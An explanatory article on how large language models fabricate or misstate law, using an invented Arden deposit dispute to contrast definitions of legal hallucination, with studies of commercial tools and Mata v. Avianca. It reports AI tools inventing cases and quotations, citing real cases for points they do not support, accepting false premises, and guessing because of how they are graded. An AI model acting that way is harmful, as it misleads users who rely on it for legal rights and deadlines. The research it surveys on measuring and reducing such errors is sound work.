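# How large language models invent and misread the law: evidence from legal reasoning and explanation tasks

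## How a statement of law is supported, and how a language model produces one

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes a reply to whatever a user types. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes judges using LLMs to sort incoming cases and draft documents, lawyers using them to research the law and review contracts, and members of the public using them to find out what a statute means for them.

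The replies are sometimes wrong in ways peculiar to law. A model may cite a decision that no court issued, cite a real decision for a point it does not establish, or apply a real rule to facts the rule does not cover. Invented decisions became notorious in 2023 through *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had filed cases and quotations made up by ChatGPT. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, call invention the simplest failure and only part of the problem. Many people call all these errors "hallucinations", though researchers disagree about how much the word should cover. Telling the errors apart takes some knowledge of how lawyers support a statement about the law and how a model generates text.

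### Statutes, cases and citations

In a hypothetical dispute in Arden, an invented American state, Dana rents a permanently moored houseboat and pays a $1,000 deposit. On March 1, 2026, Dana moves out and leaves the landlord a forwarding address. The landlord returns the deposit on April 10, 40 days later. Does the landlord owe Dana anything more?

The place to start is a statute, which the Fifth Circuit Library's *Court Terms* defines as a law passed by a legislature. Section 12 of Arden's Rental Act has three sentences:

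> A landlord must return the deposit within 30 days after the tenant leaves the dwelling. A landlord who fails to do so owes the tenant a further sum equal to the deposit. This section does not apply if the tenant left no forwarding address.

The statute's text does not settle whether a houseboat is a "dwelling". This makes "dwelling" an open-textured term, which is a statutory word whose application is left open in some cases. Courts settle such questions one dispute at a time, and in common law systems such as those of England and the United States, their decisions become part of the law. Suppose the Arden Supreme Court considered this question in 2015 in *Moss v. Hale*, where another houseboat tenant had sued over a late deposit.

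The court explains its decision in a written opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, an opinion typically contains the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling on that question, and the outcome for the parties. The ruling, called the holding, is the part that binds later courts. In *Moss* the holding is that a permanently moored houseboat in which someone lives is a "dwelling" under section 12. The court also remarked that a camper van would probably count too. Nobody in *Moss* lived in a camper van, so the court did not need to decide the point, and the remark (lawyers call it *obiter dictum*) is not binding. One judge disagreed and wrote a dissent arguing that boats belong under shipping law. Law reports print the dissent with the majority's opinion, so a person can quote the dissent accurately, cite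 the right case, and still state the opposite of the law.

Working out a holding takes judgment, because courts rarely label it and how broadly it applies is often unclear. The encyclopedia's example is a case about a decomposing snail in a bottle of ginger beer, where the manufacturer was liable to the person who fell ill even though they had no contract. The holding might cover beverages, articles for human use, or anything that can injure people if made carelessly. Likewise, the holding in *Moss* might cover houseboats or anything a person lives in. Competent lawyers can disagree about how broad a holding is, so a case summary that one of them would reject is not necessarily wrong.

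Lawyers cite sources so that readers can check their claims. *Introduction to Basic Legal Citation* (Martin, 2013) explains that a citation identifies the document and the relevant part of it, gives readers enough information to find it in whatever library or database they have, and helps them decide whether to look it up. The citation for the houseboat case would be *Moss v. Hale*, 212 Arden 340, 346 (2015). The case begins on page 340 of volume 212 of the Arden reports, and the point in question is on page 346. Lawyers call that last page number a pinpoint citation or "pincite". *Rule B.3* of the house rules of Temple Law Review, an American law journal, generally requires a pincite when an author relies on a particular proposition in a case. In some sources the pinpoint is a paragraph or section instead of a page.

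### Which source governs a question

An authority is a source that lawyers cite to support a statement of law. A genuine authority on the right topic may still not govern the question. Whether it does depends partly on its jurisdiction, the rank of the court and its date.

*Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) states that a court must follow the decisions of higher courts that cover its location. Other courts' decisions are only persuasive, which means that their weight depends on how good their reasoning is. In the federal system, 94 district courts sit below 12 regional courts of appeals, which sit below the Supreme Court. A decision of the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit therefore binds a district court in North Carolina but not one in Ohio, which is in the Sixth Circuit. State courts form separate hierarchies. *Moss* binds every lower court in Arden. A ruling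 on houseboats from a neighboring state's supreme court does not, though an Arden judge may find it convincing. Federal trial and appeals courts do not bind Arden's courts either. A court usually follows its own earlier decisions too, but it can abandon them for reasons stronger than simply disagreeing with them.

Dates matter because both statutes and cases can lose their force. Suppose that until 2020, section 12 gave landlords 45 days. A 2018 newspaper column that gave that figure would have been right when it was published but would be wrong for Dana. The USC Law Library's *How to Confirm That Your Case Is Good Law* distinguishes reversal, where a higher court undoes a decision in the same case, from overruling, where a court rejects the precedent in a later case. Researchers check for both with a citator, a tool that lists a case's history and the later decisions that cite it. If the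 Arden Supreme Court overruled *Moss* next week, the 2015 opinion would lose its authority even though its text in the databases would stay the same.

Taranukhin and Shwartz combine these conditions in one relation, W(*c*, *a*, *k*), between a legal claim *c*, an authority *a* and a context *k*, which includes the jurisdiction, the court, the date and the stage of the proceedings. The authority warrants the claim if it exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is current, and has the rank that the answer gives it. In their main example, a person who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. The deadline is 60 days, because Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(B) allows that long when a federal agency is a party. An answer that cites the 30-day deadline in Rule 4(a)(1)(A) would be wrong for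 this person, even though that rule is real and governs ordinary civil appeals.

### From the rule to the result

Deciding what follows when the text of a statute meets a set of facts is called statutory reasoning. For Dana it goes like this:

1. Find the rule. It is section 12, in the version in force in March 2026.
2. Interpret its terms. Under *Moss*, a permanently moored houseboat in which someone lives is a "dwelling".
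3. Match the conditions to the facts. Dana paid a deposit and left the dwelling on March 1. The landlord took 40 days to return the money, and the limit is 30.
4. Check for exceptions. Section 12 does not apply to tenants who leave no forwarding address, but Dana left one.
5. Conclude. The landlord owes Dana a further $1,000.

A small change in the facts can change the answer. Without the forwarding address, Dana would get nothing more, however late the landlord was. If Dana had taken the boat out sailing every weekend, the landlord could ask the court to distinguish *Moss*, that is, to decline to follow it because the facts differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a court may do this only if the new ruling keeps all the factors in the old one, adds something to them, and is consistent with the result of the earlier case.

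American law schools teach a shorter version of these steps called IRAC, for issue, rule, application and conclusion. A lawyer spots the legal question in the facts, recalls the rule that governs it (which may differ between California and New York), works out which facts matter under the rule and what they imply, and states the outcome. IRAC has no separate step for interpreting terms or checking exceptions, so both have to happen within the rule and application steps. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 162 tests of legal reasoning for language models, uses IRAC to sort its tests.

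German law students learn a related form called subsumption. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, a set of German-law tests for language models, set out its four parts, which a student would write for Dana roughly as follows. The *Obersatz* raises the possibility: the landlord might owe a further $1,000 under section 12, which requires that Dana left a dwelling. The *Definition* gives the meaning of the term: a dwelling includes a permanently moored houseboat in which someone lives. The *Subsumtion* ties the facts to the definition: Dana lived on this boat, and it never left its mooring. The *Ergebnis* is the result: Dana left a dwelling. The student then does the same for each remaining condition. (Confusingly, *Subsumtion* is the name both of the single step and of the whole method.)

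This way of writing, with the conclusion last, is called the *Gutachtenstil*, or appraisal style, whereas German judgments put the result first. *On the Suitability of pre-trained foundational LLMs for Analysis* (2024) likens the appraisal style to IRAC in structure and purpose. Nagl and colleagues note, however, that German analysis starts from codified rules, while common law reasoning proceeds mainly by analogy to earlier cases. They also note that fluent prose can hide a missing *Subsumtion*, which matters when judging machine-written answers. A text can name the rule, define its terms and state a result without connecting them to the facts.

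### How a model generates an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it is not designed to go through those steps. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next one, the software picks one, and the process repeats with the longer text. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, write this as sampling from Pr[*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁], the probability of the *n*th token given the ones before it. The probabilities depend on the model's internal numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well.

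Suppose someone asks how many days an Arden landlord has to return a deposit on a home. Much of the writing about Arden's deposits dates from before 2020, and some of it concerns section 14 of the Act, which gives landlords of shops and offices 60 days. The model might then assign a probability of 60% to "45", 30% to "30" and 10% to "60".

The software picks among these tokens using a setting called temperature, written τ. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, while raising it makes the probabilities more equal.

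| Temperature | "45" (old law) | "30" (correct) | "60" (shops and offices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |

At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, so in theory the same question always gets the same answer. Dahl and colleagues add that some variation may persist in practice because of how companies build and run their models. They also warn that a higher temperature can make false statements more frequent, as it will when the likeliest token is the true one. In this example the likeliest token is false, so the model at temperature 0 gives the outdated figure every time. Temperature controls how much answers vary but does not correct the underlying probabilities. The settings in ordinary use are well above zero, so a user who asks the same legal question twice may get two different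 answers. In their 2026 tests, Nagl and colleagues used the values that the models' providers recommend, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.0.

The model produces citations and any explanations of its answers by the same process. In the training text, a volume number, reporter abbreviation, page and year nearly always follow a case name, so the model generates them too, in the right format whether or not the case exists. Many current models generate lengthy reasoning before they reply, which often helps, but that reasoning is also a series of predicted tokens, and nothing guarantees that the conclusion will follow from it.

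### Answering with and without documents

The model described so far answers from its training alone, which is called a closed-book answer. The main alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) divides into two steps. First, a search system searches a collection for documents relevant to the question. It may match keywords or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. Second, the software adds the retrieved documents to the model's prompt alongside the user's question, and the model generates a reply from both.

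For the deposit question, a RAG system would search Arden's statutes, find the current section 12 and add its text to the prompt. With "within 30 days" in the prompt, the probability of "30" should rise far above that of "45". The user also gets a source to check. But the system can still retrieve the wrong document, and because the model still generates its answer by predicting tokens, it can also misreport the right one.

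### Four wrong answers about the houseboat

Each of these sentences could appear in a model's reply to Dana, and each is wrong in its own way.

- Fabricated authority: "The Arden Supreme Court held in *Pike v. Lowell*, 198 Arden 77 (2009), that a houseboat is a dwelling." There is no such case.
- Misgrounded claim: "Landlords must pay interest on late deposits. *Moss v. Hale*, 212 Arden 340, 346 (2015)." The case is real, but it concerns only the meaning of "dwelling".
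- Misapplied rule: "Section 14 allows 60 days, so the landlord paid on time." Section 14 is real, but it covers shops and offices.
- Incoherent reasoning: "The limit is 30 days and the landlord took 40, so the landlord met the deadline." Both figures are right, and the conclusion contradicts them.

A reader can catch the contradiction about the deadline without looking up the law, and can find out that *Pike v. Lowell* is invented by searching for it. Checking the claim about interest takes more work because someone has to read *Moss*. To find the mistake about section 14, someone has to compare the section's conditions with Dana's facts. A correct answer doesn't prove that its support is sound, since, as Hu and colleagues point out, a model can reach a legally correct answer through invalid steps. The sentence about *Pike v. Lowell* is similar, because a permanently moored houseboat with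 someone living in it is a dwelling in Arden, but a different case establishes this.

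## What counts as a legal hallucination

Almost everyone would call *Pike v. Lowell*, the invented houseboat case, a hallucination. People disagree about the other wrong answers Dana received, such as the real case cited for a rule about interest, or the 60-day limit that covers only shops and offices. In 2024 Dahl and colleagues noted that researchers had no universally accepted definition of hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that AI research still has none, and that the share of papers defining the term has been falling since 2021. Without a shared definition, error rates are hard to compare, because a wider definition counts more of the same answers as hallucinations.

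Three of the definitions that legal researchers have proposed are precise enough to apply to the same set of answers.

### Conflict with the prompt, the training text or the facts

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) argues that people should specify the "world" an output is supposed to match before calling it a hallucination. Dahl and colleagues list three things a response can conflict with.

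- The prompt: a model summarizes an opinion that the user has pasted in, and gets it wrong. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) gives the examples of misstating a case's holding and attributing a legal standard to the wrong authority.
- The training text: a model produces something that its training text does not support, whether or not it is true. A model trained only on *Pride and Prejudice* that correctly gave Voldemort's real name would be hallucinating in this sense.
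- The facts of the world: a model misstates the law, whatever its prompt and training text contain.

Sometimes a model can avoid one conflict only by creating another. If Dana pastes in the 2018 newspaper column and asks how long the landlord has, the answer "45 days" agrees with the prompt but conflicts with current law, while "30 days" does the reverse. Dahl and colleagues suggest that the right trade-off may depend on the user. People without lawyers are probably safest with a model that puts the facts first, but experienced lawyers might prefer one that sticks to what they give it.

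They also point out that departing from the training text can be useful, for example when a lawyer wants an analogy that nobody has tried. Their study therefore measured only conflict with facts about the world, which they think no lawyer can tolerate. When a model declined to answer, they counted the reply as free of hallucination.

### Correctness and groundedness

Magesh and colleagues wrote their definition of hallucination for research tools that use RAG, which are meant to give true answers and cite sources for them. They score the truth of an answer and its citations separately.

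The first score is for correctness. A response is correct if it is accurate and relevant, even if it answers only part of the question. It is incorrect if it contains any false information. If the tool declines to answer or gives an irrelevant answer, the response counts as a refusal.

Correct responses then get a score for groundedness. A response is grounded if its key statements cite sources that support them, and ungrounded if they cite nothing. It is misgrounded if they cite a source that the tool has misread or that does not apply. The overall labels follow from the two scores:

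- hallucinated = incorrect or misgrounded
- accurate = correct and grounded
- incomplete = refusal or ungrounded

Magesh and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* is accurate. A "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* is hallucinated, even though the statement of law is true, because *Miranda* is not about marriage. They class a "yes" with no citation as incomplete, because it asserts nothing false.

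Computer scientists use "grounded" differently, to mean that a response sticks to the documents the model was given, even if they are unsuitable. Suppose a tool retrieves an Ohio decision for a question about North Carolina law, and the model reports it faithfully as the answer. A computer scientist could call this response grounded, but Magesh and colleagues call it misgrounded because they judge the search system and the model together and consider whether the cited source governs the question.

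### Warrant

Taranukhin and Shwartz define legal hallucination as making consequential legal claims without warrant. A claim is consequential if changing its truth value could plausibly change what the user does. For example, "You have 30 days to appeal" is consequential, while "deadlines vary, so check the local rules" usually isn't. An evaluator checks each consequential claim against the five conditions of the relation W(*c*, *a*, *k*): existence, support, applicability, currency and correctly stated rank.

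They list eight ways to fail. Their examples are American, but all eight could happen to Dana.

| Failure | Example in Arden |
|---|---|
| Existence | Citing *Pike v. Lowell*, which no court decided |
| Attribution | Citing *Moss v. Hale* for a rule about interest |
| Authority status | Presenting the court's remark about camper vans as a binding holding |
| Jurisdiction | Giving a neighboring state's deadline as Arden's |
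| Temporality | Giving the 45-day limit that Arden dropped in 2020 |
| Procedural posture | Explaining how to start a claim when Dana has already lost one and needs to appeal |
| False-premise compliance | Explaining why *Moss* excluded houseboats, when it did the opposite |
| Epistemic overreach | Promising Dana $1,000 without knowing whether Dana left a forwarding address |

The table has no separate row for incoherent reasoning. An evaluator would catch "the landlord took 40 days, so the landlord met the 30-day deadline" because section 12 contradicts the conclusion. But an answer could pass if its faulty reasoning steps happened to lead to a well-supported conclusion.

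Taranukhin and Shwartz also judge the "response policy", or whether the system should have answered, narrowed its answer, asked for missing facts, warned the user, declined, or corrected a mistaken assumption. They can therefore penalize a system that avoids false claims by refusing to say anything useful.

### Three hard cases

In the first case, the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs, the wrong reply is that the person has 30 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(A). The Fourth Circuit's *Rule 4. Appeal as of Right* (2026) sets that limit "except as provided in" several other provisions, the first of which is the 60-day rule. The judgment in the example is dated May 1, 2026, so the person can file until June 30. Someone who believed the reply and didn't remember the deadline until mid-June might give up a valid right to appeal.

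In Dahl and colleagues' terms, this reply conflicts with the facts of the world. It does not clearly conflict with the prompt, because it does not account for who the opponent was but does not contradict it either. Magesh and colleagues would classify it as incorrect and therefore hallucinated. By Taranukhin and Shwartz's criteria, the authority exists and is on topic, but it does not apply to this case and supports only a narrower claim about ordinary civil appeals.

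In the second case, a real exchange, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from the legal publisher LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real 2010 decision by Judge Brinkema of a federal court in Virginia. In their preprint, they trace the mistake to the search step, since the plaintiff was called William Luther and the short opinion used the word "judge" nine times.

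This answer is false under all three definitions, but it would pass a check that the cited case exists. It agrees with the prompt but conflicts with the facts. Magesh and colleagues count it as incorrect. Under the warrant definition, it fails on attribution and on false-premise compliance, and the tool should have corrected the user's assumption that the judge existed.

In the third case, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds* rather than *Casey*, and relied on the description of *Casey* in that opinion. *Reynolds* is a real case that no court has overturned, and LexisNexis's citator displayed a positive symbol next to it.

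The answer matches its source, so a computer scientist might call it grounded. It still conflicts with current law, so Dahl et al. and Magesh et al. would count it as a hallucination. Under the warrant definition, it fails on temporality, but an evaluator who checked only the status of *Reynolds* would miss this because the claim rests on *Casey*. Taranukhin and Shwartz account for such cases by linking each claim to the authority it "implicitly relies on" as well as the one it cites.

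The table adds two easier answers on which the definitions diverge.

| Answer | Dahl and colleagues (conflict with the facts) | Magesh and colleagues | Taranukhin and Shwartz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days to appeal against the agency | Hallucination | Hallucinated: incorrect | Unwarranted: rule does not apply |
| *Luther v. Locke* as Judge Wilgarten's opinion | Hallucination | Hallucinated: incorrect | Unwarranted: no support, false premise |
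| "Undue burden", citing *Reynolds* | Hallucination | Hallucinated: incorrect | Unwarranted: not current |
| Right to same-sex marriage, citing *Miranda* | Statement of law is true; only the implied claim about *Miranda* is false | Hallucinated: misgrounded | Unwarranted: no support |
| "I can't give legal advice" on the appeal deadline | No hallucination | Incomplete: refusal | No unwarranted claim, but a failed response policy |

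All the definitions treat the three hard cases as errors, and they differ mainly in how specifically they identify what is wrong. They lead to different classifications when a true statement has a bad source and when a system refuses to answer.

### The argument for warrant, and its pilot

The case that Taranukhin and Shwartz make for their definition can be set out in five steps.

1. Users act on some of the claims in a legal answer, such as those about deadlines and eligibility.
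2. A user can rely on such a claim only if an authority meets all five conditions.
3. An authority can meet some conditions and fail others, as Rule 4(a)(1)(A) does in the appeal example.
4. Common tests check only some of the conditions, such as whether the source exists, whether it is relevant, or whether it supports the sentence next to it.
5. Evaluators should therefore check each consequential claim against its authority in the user's legal context.

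The first three steps are hard to dispute, since they describe how lawyers already check each other's work. The fourth is an empirical question of how often the common tests pass an answer that a test of warrant would fail. The appeal example is weaker evidence than it looks, because comparing the reply with the correct answer, 60 days, would catch the error without any analysis of warrant. Correct but badly supported answers, like the one citing *Miranda*, make a stronger case against scoring accuracy alone, but Magesh and colleagues' definition already covers them.

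The pilot does not establish how large the gap is. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six prompts, including the one about the Department of Veterans Affairs and a matching one in which the opponent was a private company. For each prompt they wrote three replies themselves: one stating the default rule, one refusing to help, and one giving only what the authority supported. From these 18 replies they extracted 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. They did not test any deployed model.

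All 18 outputs were labeled as passing on the existence and relevance of sources, but only seven were labeled as having an adequate response policy. Those seven were the six careful replies and the default reply about the private company, for which 30 days was the correct deadline. Every output passed on existence because the design included no replies that named an invented source. A default reply that gave a 30-day deadline for housing claims without naming any source also passed.

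The pilot shows that an evaluator can apply the labels and that the labels can diverge. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge that it does not measure how common such failures are. They propose a follow-up with 20 to 50 prompts, outputs from several public systems, and two annotators for each item. They also accept that their position would be weaker if checking warrant rarely changed the results.

### Objections to a wide definition

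The most common objection to a wide definition is that it turns ordinary legal error into "hallucination". *HalluLens* (2025) argues for reserving the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the input, and using "factuality" for whether a statement is true. On that view, a model that gives Arden's old 45-day limit is out of date rather than hallucinating if its training text supported that figure, and the remedy may be different. This distinction is useful to someone building a model, but less useful to Dana, who gets the wrong deadline either way.

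The term "hallucination" can be defined very broadly. *LexAgentHallu*, by Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), tests legal agents, which are systems that search and use other tools over several steps. It lists 27 kinds of hallucination, including wrong deadlines, missed exceptions, confusion about the rank of a source, skipped procedural steps and choosing the wrong tool. Some of these, such as missing an exception, would be called mistakes if a trainee lawyer made them. Every system tested made at least one of the 27 errors in 89% or more of its runs, partly because the multiple-choice and similar items were ones that six other models had failed on every attempt. It is hard to tell from such a high rate how bad the answers were, so Zhou and colleagues also report how many kinds of error each run contained.

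This objection is about the label, since evaluators can accept all five steps of the argument for warrant and still call most of the failures "errors". Magesh and colleagues' definition covers both false law and false support, so it seems the best compromise for general use, provided that anyone reporting a rate also says which failures it includes.

A definition of legal hallucination must also leave lawyers free to argue that the law should change, so it cannot count every departure from current law as a hallucination. Taranukhin and Shwartz say an argument can be warranted even if it loses, as long as the answer states the current law accurately, marks the proposed change as an argument, and discloses the authority against it. The landlord's lawyer could ask a model for a brief urging the Arden Supreme Court to adopt the dissent in *Moss*, but the brief would have to say that *Moss* held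 the opposite. Where the law is unsettled, Taranukhin and Shwartz would credit a system for pointing out the conflict and penalize it for presenting one side as settled.

Checking warrant is also slow. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first annotator needs 10 to 20 minutes per prompt to mark the claims and link the sources, and that legal review of a difficult item adds 20 to 40 minutes. They allow 125 to 250 expert hours for a test of 250 prompts, and warn that hard questions may take longer than their estimates, which come from a narrow pilot. Looking up whether a case exists takes far less effort, which is one reason narrower definitions persist. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), for example, covers only citation defects, including nonexistent cases, names that don't match the citation, wrong pincites and misquotations.

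### What vendors mean by the word

Companies that sell legal research tools have often used "hallucination" more narrowly than researchers do. Wellen, writing for LexisNexis in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, promised that the tool's linked citations were "100% hallucination-free" but added that "our promise is not perfection". Jeff Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer for legal products, explained the emphasis on "linked" in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). He said that a link lets the user open the source, and a missing link means that LexisNexis could not validate the citation. Magesh and colleagues object that, on this reading, a tool could answer every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still be free of hallucinations.

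Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, was less consistent. In December 2023 one executive described hallucinations as responses that "sound plausible but are completely false". A few months later Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said that RAG reduced them "to nearly zero". LawNext printed the rest of his remark, which was that made-up case names and statutes had become uncommon. This claim about made-up citations is compatible with the rates of 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues found for commercial tools, because their count also includes false statements of law and real cases that don't support the answer. Pfeifer likewise said that the researchers had taken "a wider position" on what a hallucination is.

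*How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (Dahn, August 2024) argues for replacing the word "hallucination" with "errors", because people often take "hallucination" to mean fabrication, while customers may worry at least as much about real cases that are wrong for the question. Dahn considers a bad reference in an otherwise correct answer fairly harmless, since a researcher who reads the source will notice. Magesh and colleagues think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot. Both could be right about different users. A lawyer who opens every source is fairly safe, but the lawyers in *Mata* didn't read theirs, and someone like Dana may not know how to tell a holding from a dissent.

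LexisNexis has since renamed its post *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* (Wellen, 2024) and now calls the citations "verified and reliable". LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* found that several other companies had also softened their claims, though the legal AI company Harvey seems never to have promised output free of hallucinations. An attorney who used the LexisNexis tool quoted the post's original wording to a US court to explain why they had trusted its citations, and the court fined the attorney $3,500.

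## Invented cases, statutes and quotations

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were opposing a motion to dismiss their client's injury claim against an airline. Their limited research subscription made federal precedents hard to find, so they used ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, lists at least six nonexistent decisions cited in their filing, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with made-up quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what looked like copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The fine was partly for the original filing and partly for defending it instead of correcting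 it.

ChatGPT could imitate a judicial opinion for a case that didn't exist because the form of legal writing is much easier to learn than the facts about particular cases.

### Why models invent citations

A model can reliably reproduce the format of an Arden citation because the format never changes, but no pattern connects the houseboat dispute in *Moss v. Hale* with volume 212, page 340. The model can get those numbers right only if they appeared in its training text and it retained them.

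Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, draw the same contrast between spelling, which models rarely get wrong, and birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Lengthy reasoning helps with some errors but not with this kind. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" ten times out of ten, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it replies, spelled the word out and counted correctly. A model cannot work out by reasoning that *Moss* begins on page 340, though reasoning might lead it to admit that it is unsure.

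Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a theorem about such facts. It concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Applied to Arden, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose the training text mentions Arden decisions a million times, and 200,000 of those mentions are of decisions that appear nowhere else in the text.
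2. By a statistical rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of one-off mentions (here 20%) estimates how often the next mention would be of a decision that has not come up before. Many one-offs are a sign that many more decisions are still missing.
3. Pretraining pushes a model to match the frequencies in the text, a property called calibration. A calibrated weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is right about the rain on 30% of those days. A calibrated model would put about 20% of its probability on decisions that were not in its training text.
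4. The model cannot tell which of the unseen citations are real, and far more combinations of names, volumes and pages are false than true.
5. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to citations that do not exist.

The theorem puts a lower limit on the rate of invention, which holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

> hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

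*M* is the share of one-off facts and *n* is the number of items in the training text. For a million items, the last term is 0.7 percentage points, and the term before it is tiny if possible falsehoods vastly outnumber facts. A perfectly calibrated model would then invent at least 19% of the Arden citations it generated. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the model generates text without a prompt, and that no unseen fact is much more likely than the others.

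In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". Their proof compares writing citations with sorting them. Picture a pile of citations, half of them real and half random inventions in the right format. The model sorts the pile by labeling a citation real whenever it assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. The share of errors in the text it generates is then at least

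> 2 × (share of the pile sorted wrongly) − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

If the last two terms are small, a model that misclassifies 15% of a mix of real and false citations will get at least about 30% of its own citations wrong. A model that cannot tell real citations from false ones will therefore generate some false ones, unless it is badly calibrated or declines to answer.

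It is less clear that one-off facts explain invented cases. Kalai and Vempala doubted that such facts explain invented references to articles and books. Published works tend to appear in many places, such as indexes and other works' references, so few should be one-offs. They suggested that limited capacity might be to blame instead, since a model also has to store many other kinds of information. The same doubt applies to well-known court decisions, though an obscure trial court ruling might well appear only once.

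The theorem also does not cover outdated law. *Innovation* (2026), a follow-up to the 2023 paper, notes that a "fact" in its framework is any statement in the body of documents from which the training text comes, so Arden's old 45-day limit could count as a fact.

The theorem does not make invention inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues note that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. Companies train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements, but Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of producing the right citation would score 0.1 on average by guessing and zero by abstaining,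 so this grading rewards guessing. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but might still have scored "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident, and deducting nine points for each wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right would then score −8 on average, so abstaining would be better. This part of their explanation is an argument about incentives rather than an experiment. It seems plausible for law, where a person who asks for a supporting case usually wants a case rather than a statement that the model can't supply one.

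### What models could recall about real cases in 2024

Dahl and colleagues made the first large measurement. They drew 5,000 decisions from each of three levels of the federal courts, spread across years and regions, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 about them. They ran more than 800,000 queries across 14 tasks. All the cases were real, so the study measured whether models could state facts about a case the user had named, not how often they make up a case when asked for one.

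For nine tasks, Dahl and colleagues had the right answers from legal databases. They set the temperature to 0 and computed the hallucination rate as the share of answers that did not match:

> rate = (1/*N*) × (number of answers that differ from the known answer)

The other five tasks, such as stating a case's holding, had no ready-made answers. For these they asked each question twice at temperature 1 and had GPT-4 judge whether the two replies contradicted each other:

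> rate ≥ (1/*N*) × (number of pairs that contradict each other)

If a model answers once that *Moss* covers houseboats and once that it doesn't, at least one reply is false. If it gives the wrong answer both times, the test misses the error, so the second formula gives only a lower bound on the error rate. These five tasks also used only 100 cases per court level, which makes their rates less precise.

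GPT-4 did best of the four models overall. The table gives its rates, with "≥" marking the lower bounds.

| Question about the case | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | – |
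| What is a quotation from it? | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| Which case does it cite? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| When was it overruled? | 73% | – | – |
| Does it agree with this other case? | 45% | – | – |
| What are the facts? | ≥46% | ≥75% | ≥71% |
| How did it reach this court? | ≥47% | ≥66% | ≥73% |
| What happened to it afterwards? | ≥8% | ≥45% | ≥48% |
| What was the main legal question? | ≥57% | ≥81% | ≥76% |
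| What did it hold? | ≥60% | ≥83% | ≥77% |

Across the nine tasks with known answers, the rates ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. People often quote these two figures as the rate at which models get the law wrong, but they depend heavily on the mix of questions. Several of the questions are easier or harder than they look:

- A model can score well on existence by always saying yes, and Dahl and colleagues found that the models tended to do so even for fake cases. Llama 2 went the other way when its prompt included worked examples, and denied that any of the cases existed.
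- The citation in the prompt gives away the answer for the Supreme Court, which has its own series of reports. The district courts' series covers 94 courts.
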